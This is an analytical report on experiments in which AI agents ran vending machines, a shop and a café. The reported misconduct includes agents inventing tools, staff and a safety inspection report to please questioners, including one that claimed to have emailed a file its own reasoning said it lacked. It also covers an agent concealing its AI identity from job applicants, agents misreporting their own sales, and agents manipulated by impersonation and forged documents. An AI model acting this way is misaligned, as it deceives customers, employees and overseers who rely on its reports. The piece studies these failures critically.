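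Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this. It notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was using Slack although its instructions referred to email, and that Claudius had discovered some of this. The instructions also called it the "owner" of the business and gave it a home office, which might suggest a person. But they plainly described it as a digital agent, so confusing instructions can explain only part of the episode.

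Claudius's recovery is nearly as worrying as its confusion, because it escaped one false story by inventing another, and nothing in the account suggests that it checked either. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI had also acted on an explanation it had made up. But the episode with Claudius happened once, with a model that Anthropic has since replaced several times, and the company's account of the second phase describes no repeat.

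### Made-up tools, staff and documents

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, and had tried six models. Its *Safety Report* (2025) puts total sales at more than $14,000, or roughly $2,000 a machine, from more than 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly intervened.

Andon Labs' staff read nearly all the messages between agents and customers. They use other language models to check the rest of the agents' output, which is far longer. One set of models checks short, overlapping stretches as they appear and flags obvious problems, but often can't determine whether a statement is true because it lacks the context. So from time to time, the staff also feed long stretches of the history to a reasoning model. They also give the agents a place to keep notes, tell them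 nobody else can see it, and monitor it too.

This monitoring turned up several elaborate fabrications. In one, Backlund asked an agent running GPT-5 how it was using Amazon without a visible browser. The agent described a script that filled a shopping basket and stopped just before payment. When he asked for details, it gave a name for the tool and a list of its inputs, but the tool did not exist. Backlund then threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, and the agent offered to stop using the tool but still did not admit to inventing it.

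Another agent ran on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Petersson asked it who on its team made sure prices were fair. It described a pricing and finance team with four roles, and when he asked for names, it gave four. Its reasoning had included a reminder not to fabricate real names, and it then picked generic ones.

Petersson also asked an agent running the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection report. No such report existed, but the agent gave him a link, summarized the findings (minor wear on the cabinet hinges, since fixed) and claimed it had emailed him the file.

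Andon Labs acknowledges that it is often hard to tell deception from an honest mistake, because an agent might have lost the right information from its context window. The inspection report is a clearer case of deception, because the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had no file and could not send email, then claimed otherwise. Andon Labs published no reasoning for the GPT-5 agent, so it is harder to tell whether that agent was lying or believed what it said.

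Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found was of this type, in which an agent invents something to please the person asking. All three questions were leading, because they assumed that the tool, the team or the document existed, and the people asking worked for Andon Labs. A few striking examples can't show how often agents do this with ordinary customers, but customers often ask leading questions innocently. An invented safety inspection could do much more harm than an invented pricing team.

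Some failures came from the scaffold. The agents could see only a Slack user's name, so some users copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to approve the purchase. Another customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend, and a vending machine's agent wrote an email to MIT on the customer's behalf, asking about licensing new algorithms. Human review blocked that email too. The financial results were poor even though people had stopped some of the worst decisions.

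### Phase two: visible costs and slower quotes

In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which the shopkeeper ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic rewrote the shopkeeper's instructions and improved its tools, but did not train a special model for the job or add defences against manipulation.

| Problem in phase one | Change in phase two |
|---|---|
| Claudius sold goods for less than they had cost | The inventory system always showed the purchase cost |
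| It had trouble keeping track of customers and orders | It got customer relationship software, which records customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries |
| It quoted low prices and fast delivery without checking | Its instructions made it research both before replying |
| Its search tools were weak | It could use a web browser to compare suppliers, prices and delivery terms |
| It risked buying goods for customers who never paid | It could create payment links and collect the money first |
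| It gave away discounts | Anthropic strengthened the prompts and added a manager agent |

Claudius could also set reminders and collect feedback through online forms. It still could not pay for anything, so a person continued to check each purchase.

Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up the price and delivery time when someone asked for a new product, instead of guessing. Claudius then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares this requirement to bureaucracy in human firms, where checklists preserve lessons that individual employees would otherwise forget.

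The business, which Claudius named "Vendings and Stuff", also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

Another agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks. It had its own tools for placing images on products and ordering them. Its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. Based on Anthropic's charts, The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the profit margin on stress balls above 40 per cent and the loss on "Vendings and Stuff" hats at 50 per cent. Anthropic is not sure why the hats were so cheap. Some tungsten cubes finally made money too, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser machine to etch logos itself.

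Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Its products may also have helped. Lewis-Kraus describes a near-total ban on branded merchandise at Anthropic, so employees may have had nowhere else to buy a company stress ball. That lack of competition would have made it easier for Clothius to get a good margin.

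The broad trend towards profit is clear. The Decoder describes a chart of weekly results from March to December 2025, with heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October onwards. Anthropic says, slightly more cautiously, that loss-making weeks were "largely eliminated". The chart combines all the locations, so profits at one machine could offset losses at another. Anthropic also doesn't list the costs it deducted. In a business this small, fees for running the models or wages for filling the fridges could easily turn a profit into a loss.

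### Seymour Cash, the manager

Anthropic added a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash, hoping that a manager would pressure Claudius to perform. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back through a Slack channel for the agents. Graham told CBS News that the two agents negotiated until they agreed on a price to offer the customer.

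After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half. Cash also denied more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but it approved about eight for every one it denied, which implies more than 800 approvals. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, its chief executive.

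Anthropic doesn't give the amounts needed to tell whether customers got more out of the shop overall. Suppose a shop starts with 100 discounts of $2 and ten refunds of $10, for a total of $300. Cutting discounts by 80 per cent and tripling refunds would raise the total to $340. If the shop had started with only two refunds, the same changes would cut the total from $220 to $100. Refunds also rise when a shop takes more orders, and paying back a customer whose goods never came isn't leniency. The tripling therefore doesn't prove that Cash merely replaced one kind of generosity with another, though it looks bad.

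Cash also made a small arithmetic error in a message to Claudius about financial discipline. It gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but said that $12,287.25 remained. The correct figure is $12,350.80, a difference of $63.55. The target was ambitious, since Andon Labs' seven machines had together sold a little over $14,000 worth of goods by late August. In the same message, Cash banned prices with a margin below 50 per cent, though the margin on the hats was clearly lower than that.

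#### Why the same model makes a poor supervisor

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a shopkeeper wrongly accepts ten out of every 100 bad deals. An independent supervisor who misses one bad deal in ten would let only one of those ten through. A supervisor who makes the same mistakes as the shopkeeper might let all ten through, and the business would be paying for a second check that stopped nothing.

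Cash and Claudius were much closer to the second case. As Anthropic points out, they were the same underlying model, so the same training had made both eager to please, and they probably had the same gaps in knowledge. Cash also got much of its information from Claudius, so if Claudius had accepted a customer's story, Cash may have received it as fact.

The Indie Feed reports that the two agents came to make similar decisions, and that Petersson suspects they remain helpful assistants however strongly the prompt tells them otherwise. Different instructions can still make two copies of a model behave differently, and Cash did refuse some requests. Petersson's explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has published a comparison with a manager built on a different model. Some decisions may not need a manager. A few lines of ordinary code could reject any price below cost, regardless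 of what a customer said.

#### Talking through the night

Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one exchange about "eternal transcendence", Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work that had produced $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents, though the company had machines in at most three cities on two continents. Claudius replied in the same style and listed 27 notes recording the achievement.

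Andon Labs saw a darker version of this in a company with a chief executive agent and two other agents. Customers were waiting for refunds, and the Andon Labs staff who handled them by hand had not replied for a while. The chief executive, running on Claude Sonnet 4, filled its reasoning with capital letters and phrases about a nuclear payment apocalypse, and created many useless notes and tasks. At one point it complained that nobody had responded for more than 30 minutes.

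Andon Labs found that such language tended to grow over time, and that agents were wordier and less professional with each other than with customers. A likely reason is that each message becomes part of the text the other agent continues from, so an excited message leads to a slightly more excited reply. At night, no customers interrupt the exchange.

Despite the talk of empires, Andon Labs saw no agent try to seize power. The operations agents did not overrule the chief executive, and no agent resisted maintenance or being shut down. In extreme cases, however, agents became so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night conversations by using more forceful prompts.

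### Onions and an election

A product engineer asked Claudius to consider a contract for a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If they cost more than $260, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if they cost less, the customer would pay the shop.

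Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised.

Many human shopkeepers would not know that law either, but the terms were a bad idea even without it. The shop would have been betting on the price of onions without selling any or earning a margin. At $0.90 a pound, it would have owed the customer $100. Cash had chosen $0.65 because it was the middle of one supplier's price range, which is a poor basis for a bet. Neither Claudius nor the manager whose job was to catch such mistakes saw a problem.

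Cash almost didn't become chief executive. During a vote on the new agent's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without giving evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. Anthropic's staff had to take back control and give the role to Cash. The Indie Feed says that the human chief executive resigned the next day.

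Claudius had accepted a claim about other people's votes and then confused choosing a name for an executive with choosing the executive. The incident also showed a weakness in using a manager as a safeguard, because a customer who can't persuade the manager may be able to persuade the shopkeeper that someone else is in charge.

### The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

Anthropic's employees eventually tired of tricking Claudius, so the company looked for new people to challenge it. It lent a vending machine to the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tested the set-ups from both phases. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, ran the trial, according to WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025). The details below come from other outlets' summaries of the newspaper's story.

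The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Within days, reporters had persuaded it to declare an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved that order. The reporters wanted to see what would happen, and an owner with real money at stake might have refused it.

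Anthropic then supplied the second version, in which another agent, Seymour Cash, supervised the shopkeeper. Reporters forged documents to stage a boardroom coup, and both agents believed the documents were real. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* mentions a full context window as one possible reason the shopkeeper didn't follow its own rules. A full context window might explain why the shopkeeper forgot a rule, but it doesn't explain as well why the agents trusted forged documents.

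Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that the trial ended after three weeks. Slashdot's headline puts the loss in the hundreds of dollars, but its text and The Decoder both put it above $1,000. Graham saw the chaos as a road map for improvement.

The trial shows that the second set-up could fail badly with different customers, at a time when Anthropic's own shops were making money. These customers were not typical, though, because they were reporters trying to break the shop.

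### What made the shop profitable?

Anthropic made its changes in overlapping stages and had no control group, such as a machine that kept the old set-up. It also says the two phases had no clear dividing line. The evidence supports some explanations of the improvement better than others.

The case is fairly strong for the changes that removed a specific obstacle. An agent that can't see what an item cost can easily sell it at a loss by accident, and showing the cost fixes that. Payment links protect the shop from customers who order and never pay. Both claims are believable without a controlled trial, though only a trial could show how much money each change saved. An agent can still choose a bad price when it can see the cost, as happened with the hats.

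Anthropic also saw quotes rise and delivery estimates lengthen, which is some direct evidence that the forced price checks had an effect. Their contribution to profit is less certain. The Decoder goes further and says that structure drives profitability more than raw intelligence, but nobody tested this by running the old model with the new procedures or the new model without them.

The better models probably helped, since later models also earn more in simulated shops, where the scaffold stays the same. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and the run of weekly profits began in October. But several other changes could also have taken effect by then.

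One of those changes, Anthropic acknowledges, was that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. That would have cut discounts under any manager, so it is hard to credit Cash with even the 80 per cent drop. New locations and merchandise also gave the business more ways to make money, whether or not Claudius had become a better shopkeeper.

Anthropic could fairly easily have run a cleaner test by giving the two San Francisco machines the same model and stock but different procedures, then swapping the procedures every few weeks. This test would still have been imperfect, because the same employees could use both machines. Anthropic called Project Vend a free-form experiment, though, and people who fix a shop's problems as soon as they see them learn a lot about what can go wrong but much less about which fixes worked.

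### Claims from 2026

In June 2026, Petersson said that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". After a year, he did not think that humans could do much better. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports these remarks but gives no sales figures, costs or comparison with humans. Petersson knows the business better than almost anyone, but he also has a commercial interest in the idea that agents can run companies. A month of the machine's accounts, compared with those of an ordinary office vending firm, would be far more convincing.

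Lichtenberg also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* asked Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, to get supplies for a conference. They tried to break it, as the *Journal*'s reporters had. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff. This looks like progress since the fake boardroom coup, although one rejected letter is weak evidence.

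Vendo had more trouble with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson said that the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

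## A store and a café with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses that need people on the premises: Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm. In each, a lead agent hired the staff, planned their work and sent them instructions. The company had concluded that running vending machines was "too easy" for the best models, according to its launch post, as summarised in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Neither business had made a profit as of its latest published figures. The two agents were mostly friendly but badly organised managers.

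### Who did what at Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave the debit card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says Luna's mission was to turn a profit. The $100,000 would have covered only 13 months of rent if Luna had bought nothing else.

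Luna chose to open a boutique for "slow living". Andon Market's home page states a belief in "the analog" and offers visitors free coffee. Luna stocked books, art prints, games, candles, granola and honey, set the prices and opening hours, designed a smiling logo and commissioned a mural. The books include *Brave New World* and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is about the dangers of advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna also registered the shop for rubbish collection and arranged a security system, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Bzh.life, a Ukrainian site relaying Bloomberg, reports that Luna found decorators on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review.

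Andon Labs obtains the permits, employs the staff and handles personnel matters, such as a worker's pay when Luna cancels a shift. A monitoring system compares the agent's behaviour with its system prompt and alerts the company when the agent breaks a rule.

The founders probably contributed to the store's poor sales by leaving price tags off the goods so that customers would have to talk to Luna. A customer picks up a telephone handset attached to an iPad, says what they have chosen and hears the price. The employees apparently don't know the prices either, according to SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026). Someone mildly curious about a mug has to ask Luna over the handset to learn that it costs $28, and many people would put it back instead.

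### Hiring by telephone

Andon Labs' team did the physical work at first. Luna then decided that it needed someone in the store every day, advertised on Indeed and interviewed about 20 people. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, quotes Petersson saying that Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes. At other times it was very demanding and turned down people with strong computer science CVs because they had never worked in retail. The founders had expected applicants who understood AI to be a good fit, but Luna's reasoning seems sounder, since the job was in a shop.

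The founders say they only watched the hiring. If so, The Next Web's claim that every consequential decision followed a human prompt is too strong, because hiring staff is one of the most consequential decisions a small shop makes.

Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. It left this out of the job advertisement, saying that disclosure would "confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". But when one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

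Luna withheld the fact that applicants would have an AI manager because it understood that some people would not want one. The omission was not caused by a failure of memory or of a tool. It helped attract applicants, which was a sensible step towards opening a shop, but it was unfair to people who would have wanted to know before giving up their time. Luna answered honestly when anyone asked, which limits the harm, though few applicants would think to ask.

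SFist also put the wages in a headline. Luna paid a man $24 an hour and two women $22, all without health benefits. Luna said the man had more experience, and he had in fact worked in retail for a long time. Three employees are too few to show whether the agent was biased.

### Lost rotas and surplus candles

Luna struggled to schedule staff. SFist reports that it scheduled nobody for the opening, while The Next Web reports that it lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. The two reports may describe the same mistake. Further scheduling errors later in April closed the store for three days.

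The founders were impressed with the employee handbook that Luna wrote but less so with its memory, which would explain most of the trouble with the rota. A current model can easily write a rota, but maintaining one means finding the latest version each time an employee asks to swap a shift, changing it, and checking it again before the weekend. If the agent agrees to a swap on Slack and never updates the file, the file is wrong from then on. Backlund told ABC News that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but might lack something "more strategic", though the rota suggests it also struggled with basic record-keeping.

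The agent also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus up for sale. Disposable covers often come in bulk, so the quantity may be weak evidence of poor judgement, but offering them to customers of a lifestyle boutique is harder to justify.

Luna ordered too many candles, which made the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It may have forgotten its earlier orders, or it may have remembered them but had little variety in its ideas. A model asked each week what a slow-living shop should sell will tend to give much the same answer, and candles are an obvious one. A human buyer working in the shop would see the unsold candles before ordering more.

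The logo's face was slightly different in every version, on both the merchandise and the mural, most likely because Luna had an image generator redraw it each time. These programs create each picture from a description and rarely produce the same one twice. Sending one saved file to every printer would have prevented the differences. On some goods the face did not print properly and left a plain circle, which may have been the printer's fault.

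Luna also tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan, apparently after getting stuck near the top of Yelp's alphabetical menu of locations. The agents in TheAgentCompany had similar trouble with ordinary websites.

The payment failures were worse for business. In June, two members of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, visited the store and tried to buy mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorised to accept cash, card or phone payments. The visitors spent about two weeks emailing Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that didn't work, and sometimes didn't reply, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

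The shop's design was partly to blame. A shop can normally keep selling while its human manager is at lunch, but Andon Market routed every sale through one agent, so any interruption to the agent effectively closed the shop, even with an employee behind the counter.

### The dismissal

In mid-August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* describes this as the first known case of an AI manager firing a human, though Luna showed less initiative than the word "firing" suggests.

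After the store opened, Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no action under the employment contract. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the store's policies, review the attendance records and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

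World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*, relaying the *San Francisco Standard*, lists other grounds Andon Labs gave, including leaving during shifts, taking the company's credit card home and throwing away good stock. It also reports that the engineers had to investigate repeatedly before they could conclude that the conduct broke the handbook.

Other accounts describe Luna as even more lenient. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a German trade report, reports 27 late arrivals for which Luna gave no warning. That is hard to reconcile with the months of warnings described in The Next Web. The 27 may include other employees' late arrivals, or one account may include only formal warnings.

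Changing the model did not make Luna stricter. In July, when Luna ran on Claude Fable 5, an employee messaged to say they were running 30 minutes behind. They sent no further word, and the store opened 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe" and logged the episode as no issue. The reply was reasonable for a half-hour delay, but a manager would normally follow up on a 91-minute one, particularly when nobody else was there to open the store.

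Andon Labs titled its account "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire" and replayed the case on seven leading models. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, and that the experiment had not shown AI to be more ruthless. He is very likely right about the dismissal, given the attendance record.

His second point rests on a weak test because Luna did not reach the decision unprompted. Andon Labs' engineers asked whether a particular person was still a good fit, which hints at an answer, and when Luna proposed a warning, they gave it more guidance. A model that tends to please people will tell a late employee not to worry, and it may also tell its owners what they seem to want to hear, so the same tendency could explain both the months of leniency and the dismissal. Andon Labs could check this by giving a model the same records with a neutral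 question, and then with a question that leans towards keeping the worker. If the recommendation changed with the wording, the owners would in effect have made the decision themselves.

AI managers may not always be mild. According to etailment, Petersson welcomed Luna's kindness towards the staff but pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. An owner who cared only about profit could choose one of those models.

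### Working for an agent

Employees' views of Luna vary. One told the *New York Times* in April that it checked in often and wrote kindly, although he found its choice of stock "very all over the place". It was generous with days off. Ynetnews quotes workers calling the experience of having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Luna has so few staff that a couple of quotations may be most of the evidence there will ever be, and they come from people who had agreed to work for an AI.

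Luna's messages to employees were kind, but Andon Labs had to intervene several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched for it themselves, etailment reports, citing *Der Spiegel*. An employee who doesn't know the rules could easily lose a break or some pay. Some of the human support for the shop therefore came from its employees, who corrected their manager as well as stacking shelves.

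The usual picture of the store as an agent with hired staff leaves out that support. It matters more with an agent like this one than with a vending machine, because a shop assistant or barista, unlike a machine, can object to an order. Staff at the café in Stockholm often did.

### Mona and the eggs

Andon Labs wanted to move the experiment 9,000 kilometres and "add European bureaucracy", as Petersson put it in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The company signed a lease in a residential part of Stockholm and handed the premises to Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. The café opened in mid-April.

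PC Gamer reports that Mona was efficient at arranging utilities and securing permits, and that it made contracts with bakeries. In San Francisco, Andon Labs' staff had handled the permits. According to Fortune, Mona also advertised for baristas, read CVs, held phone interviews and made offers. Permits and job advertisements suit a language model because someone else has set the steps, nearly everything happens in writing, and the job ends when the form is approved.

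Running a kitchen was harder. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas replied that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from Andon Labs' own account, which also says that the baristas displayed the odder purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. PC Gamer's headline also lists 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits. One barista told the AFP news agency that "ordering isn't really her strong suit", as quoted in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*.

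Mona sometimes ordered far too much bread. At other times it ordered none, and the café had no sandwiches that day.

#### How a full context window can buy 3,000 gloves

Suppose Mona orders 500 gloves. Within a few days, newer messages have pushed the supplier's confirmation out of Mona's context window, or a summary has reduced it to a phrase about setting up supplies. Then something mentions gloves, perhaps a note about kitchen hygiene. Mona sees no sign of an order, concludes that the café needs gloves, and buys another 500. After six orders, each sensible given what was in the window at the time, Mona has bought 3,000 gloves. If the baristas have used 300 by then, 2,700 are left.

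Most people would avoid this mistake by opening the cupboard and seeing the boxes. Mona can't do that, and the café's shelves have no automatic stock count like the one in the simulated vending machines, so the agent depends on its own records and on what the baristas think to mention.

Forgetting could also explain the missing bread. An agent whose notes list a contract with a bakery may assume the bread will arrive and never send the day's order.

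The eggs and the tomatoes need another explanation, because a larger context window would not obviously have helped with either. Mona bought the eggs in the first week without knowing a relevant fact about the kitchen. With the tomatoes, it seems to have adopted the narrower aim of stopping waste and pursued it until the sandwiches no longer had fresh tomatoes.

Even for the gloves, forgetting is only a plausible cause. Six orders for 500 in the order log would point to forgetting, while a single order for 3,000 would mean that Mona misjudged how many gloves a small café needs or chose the cheapest bulk pack. A simple safeguard against both would be software that shows the agent past orders and current stock before it can buy anything. Anthropic's office shop had an inventory system, but a café would also need someone to count supplies such as napkins.

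Mona also often messaged the baristas on Slack outside their working hours. An agent has no working hours of its own, so it will send a message as soon as it writes one unless its software holds the message until the next shift. A human manager who did this would probably know they were imposing on the staff.

### Did either business make money?

Reports from the store's first weeks disagree about whether it was profitable. On 22 April, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* (Pena, 2026) included a remark that seemed to say Luna was already making a profit, but the founders' figures, published the next day, show that it was not. For the café, Daily Sabah reports the sales and how much money was left, and TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* gives the original budget.

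| Date (2026) | Business | Reported position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Andon Market | About $15,000 spent on stock, $2,000 in sales | Leib |
| Late April | Andon Market | $13,000 lost since opening | The Star |
| Early May | Andon Café | Over $5,700 in sales, under $5,000 left of more than $21,000 | Daily Sabah, TBS Graduates |
| Mid-August | Andon Market | $40,000 lost | World Journal |
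| Mid-September | Andon Market | Just over $60,000 left of $100,000, about $20,000 in sales | etailment |

The $13,000 loss is the difference between the $15,000 spent on stock and the $2,000 in sales. If the founders calculated it this way, the figure leaves out rent and wages and counts all unsold stock as a loss. It would then reflect the cost of stocking a new shop more than how well the shop was trading.

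The more informative September figures show sales of $20,000 over about five months, or roughly $130 a day. Bzh.life reports that Luna had estimated the store needed about $500 a day to break even. Even that looks low as a sales target, because rent is about $250 a day and one employee at $22 an hour costs about $175 a day over the posted opening hours, which leaves $75 to cover the cost of the goods sold.

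Luna's account also seems to omit some costs. If the store's sales revenue went back into the account, the agent had spent a little under $60,000 by September. Five months' rent and the first $15,000 of stock would use about $52,500 of that. The remainder would pay one employee for about six weeks, with nothing left for decorators, the mural or more stock. So Andon Labs was almost certainly paying some of the rent or wages from other funds. It also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the use of the model, according to etailment, which is as much as the store had taken in sales. The true loss was therefore probably at least $60,000. Set-up costs can explain only part of it, since most of the decline came well after the opening.

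High prices can't have helped. Luna priced *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* at $48, though it normally sells for $25. In the office shop, Claude had undercharged customers who haggled with it over Slack. At Andon Market, customers heard an already set price over the phone, and perhaps few of them argued.

Luna predicted in April that the store would turn a profit within three months. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders called that unlikely but hoped that better models would make the store profitable before the lease ran out. Bernama (2026), relaying *Business Insider*, reported in mid-August that the store had yet to make a profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), on a visit by SFGATE in September, was headlined "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

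Andon Labs may be content with that, since its founders said from the start that they didn't expect the store to be lucrative. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up, and admits that his own coverage helps. This is a little unfair, as the company has published failures that reflect badly on its agents. But $60,000 is not much to pay for the front page of the *New York Times*, and an ordinary shopkeeper with the same results would not get that publicity.

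The café's finances are less clear. It took in a little under $300 a day in its first three weeks, about twice the store's average, and TBS Graduates attributes much of its spending to one-time setup costs. The nearly empty account in May therefore doesn't show whether the café was starting to cover its running costs or was still operating at a loss. Andon Labs doesn't appear to have released later accounts for it.

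## Groups of agents with open-ended goals: AI Village and HurumoAI

Andon Labs put one agent in charge of each of its stores, but in AI Village, agents from rival AI companies share a chat room and a goal, usually with none of them in charge. Sage, a non-profit that publishes under the name AI Digest, has run the project since April 2025. Most of its goals have little to do with business, but its agents have sold merchandise and raised money from real people. The precursor of such "village" experiments is the simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, whose language-model characters had no business objective. HurumoAI, a start-up that the journalist Evan Ratliff staffed with agents in 2025, looks more like a company, but there is less evidence about how it performed.

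### How the Village works

Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in the group chat. It looks at screenshots to decide where to click and what to type. In principle, it can do anything a person can do with a computer, though the early agents often missed the buttons they were trying to click.

The Village started with four agents working two hours each weekday. By the end of 2025 it had 11 working four hours, according to the organisers' review of the year, Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* By June 2026 there were more than 15, at a cost of about $10,000 a month, and in July the working day grew to eight hours. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outsider, counts 27 agents in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

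Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the memory system. After every 40 actions, the software prompts the agent to write down what to remember, then starts a new session with those notes. When the notes get too long, the agent has to rewrite them. It can also ask a question about past dates, which another model answers from the full chat transcript. Agents still lose information. For example, one may stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

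At first, anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers explained buttons and solved CAPTCHAs for the agents, but they also sent them on errands and sometimes tricked them. The organisers closed the chat midway through the merchandise contest and reopened it for a holiday afterwards. Open access ended in August 2025, by Binksmith's account. The organisers now send a message at the start of each goal and perhaps one to four more a week. Viewers can still influence the results by buying things or donating.

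### The merchandise contest

In late June 2025, the organisers told four agents to each open a merchandise store and said the most profitable would win. The contest lasted just under three weeks, with 31 working hours. The agents had no money for advertising. They could use an organiser's details when a website needed to verify a person.

All four ended up selling through Printful, a print-on-demand company. The agent uploads a design and sets a price. Printful keeps part of the payment and makes each item only when someone orders it, so none of these agents could overstock, as Luna did with candles.

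Viewers soon flooded the chat with invented market news, including a 9,872 per cent surge in goldfish merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned its design of a neural network blooming like a flower and drew a bear instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet designed a shirt for an "AI Village Squirrel Squad", but the organisers say only Gemini sold something based on the fake trends.

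AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives the results, which an organiser took from the Printful accounts. The last column is the profit divided by the number of orders.

| Agent | What it sold | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Stickers and T-shirts | 24 | $564 | $126 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | T-shirts, with Japanese themes | 8 | $198 | $68 | $8.50 |
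| o3 | Two products | 8 | $111 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A T-shirt with a Japanese bear | 4 | $106 | $22 | $5.50 |

Three of the agents were wrong about how many orders they had received. Opus thought it had far more than 24, o3 thought it had none, and Gemini believed its store was a "ghost town". The organiser suspected that Opus had misread the page and that the other two had not looked at it recently.

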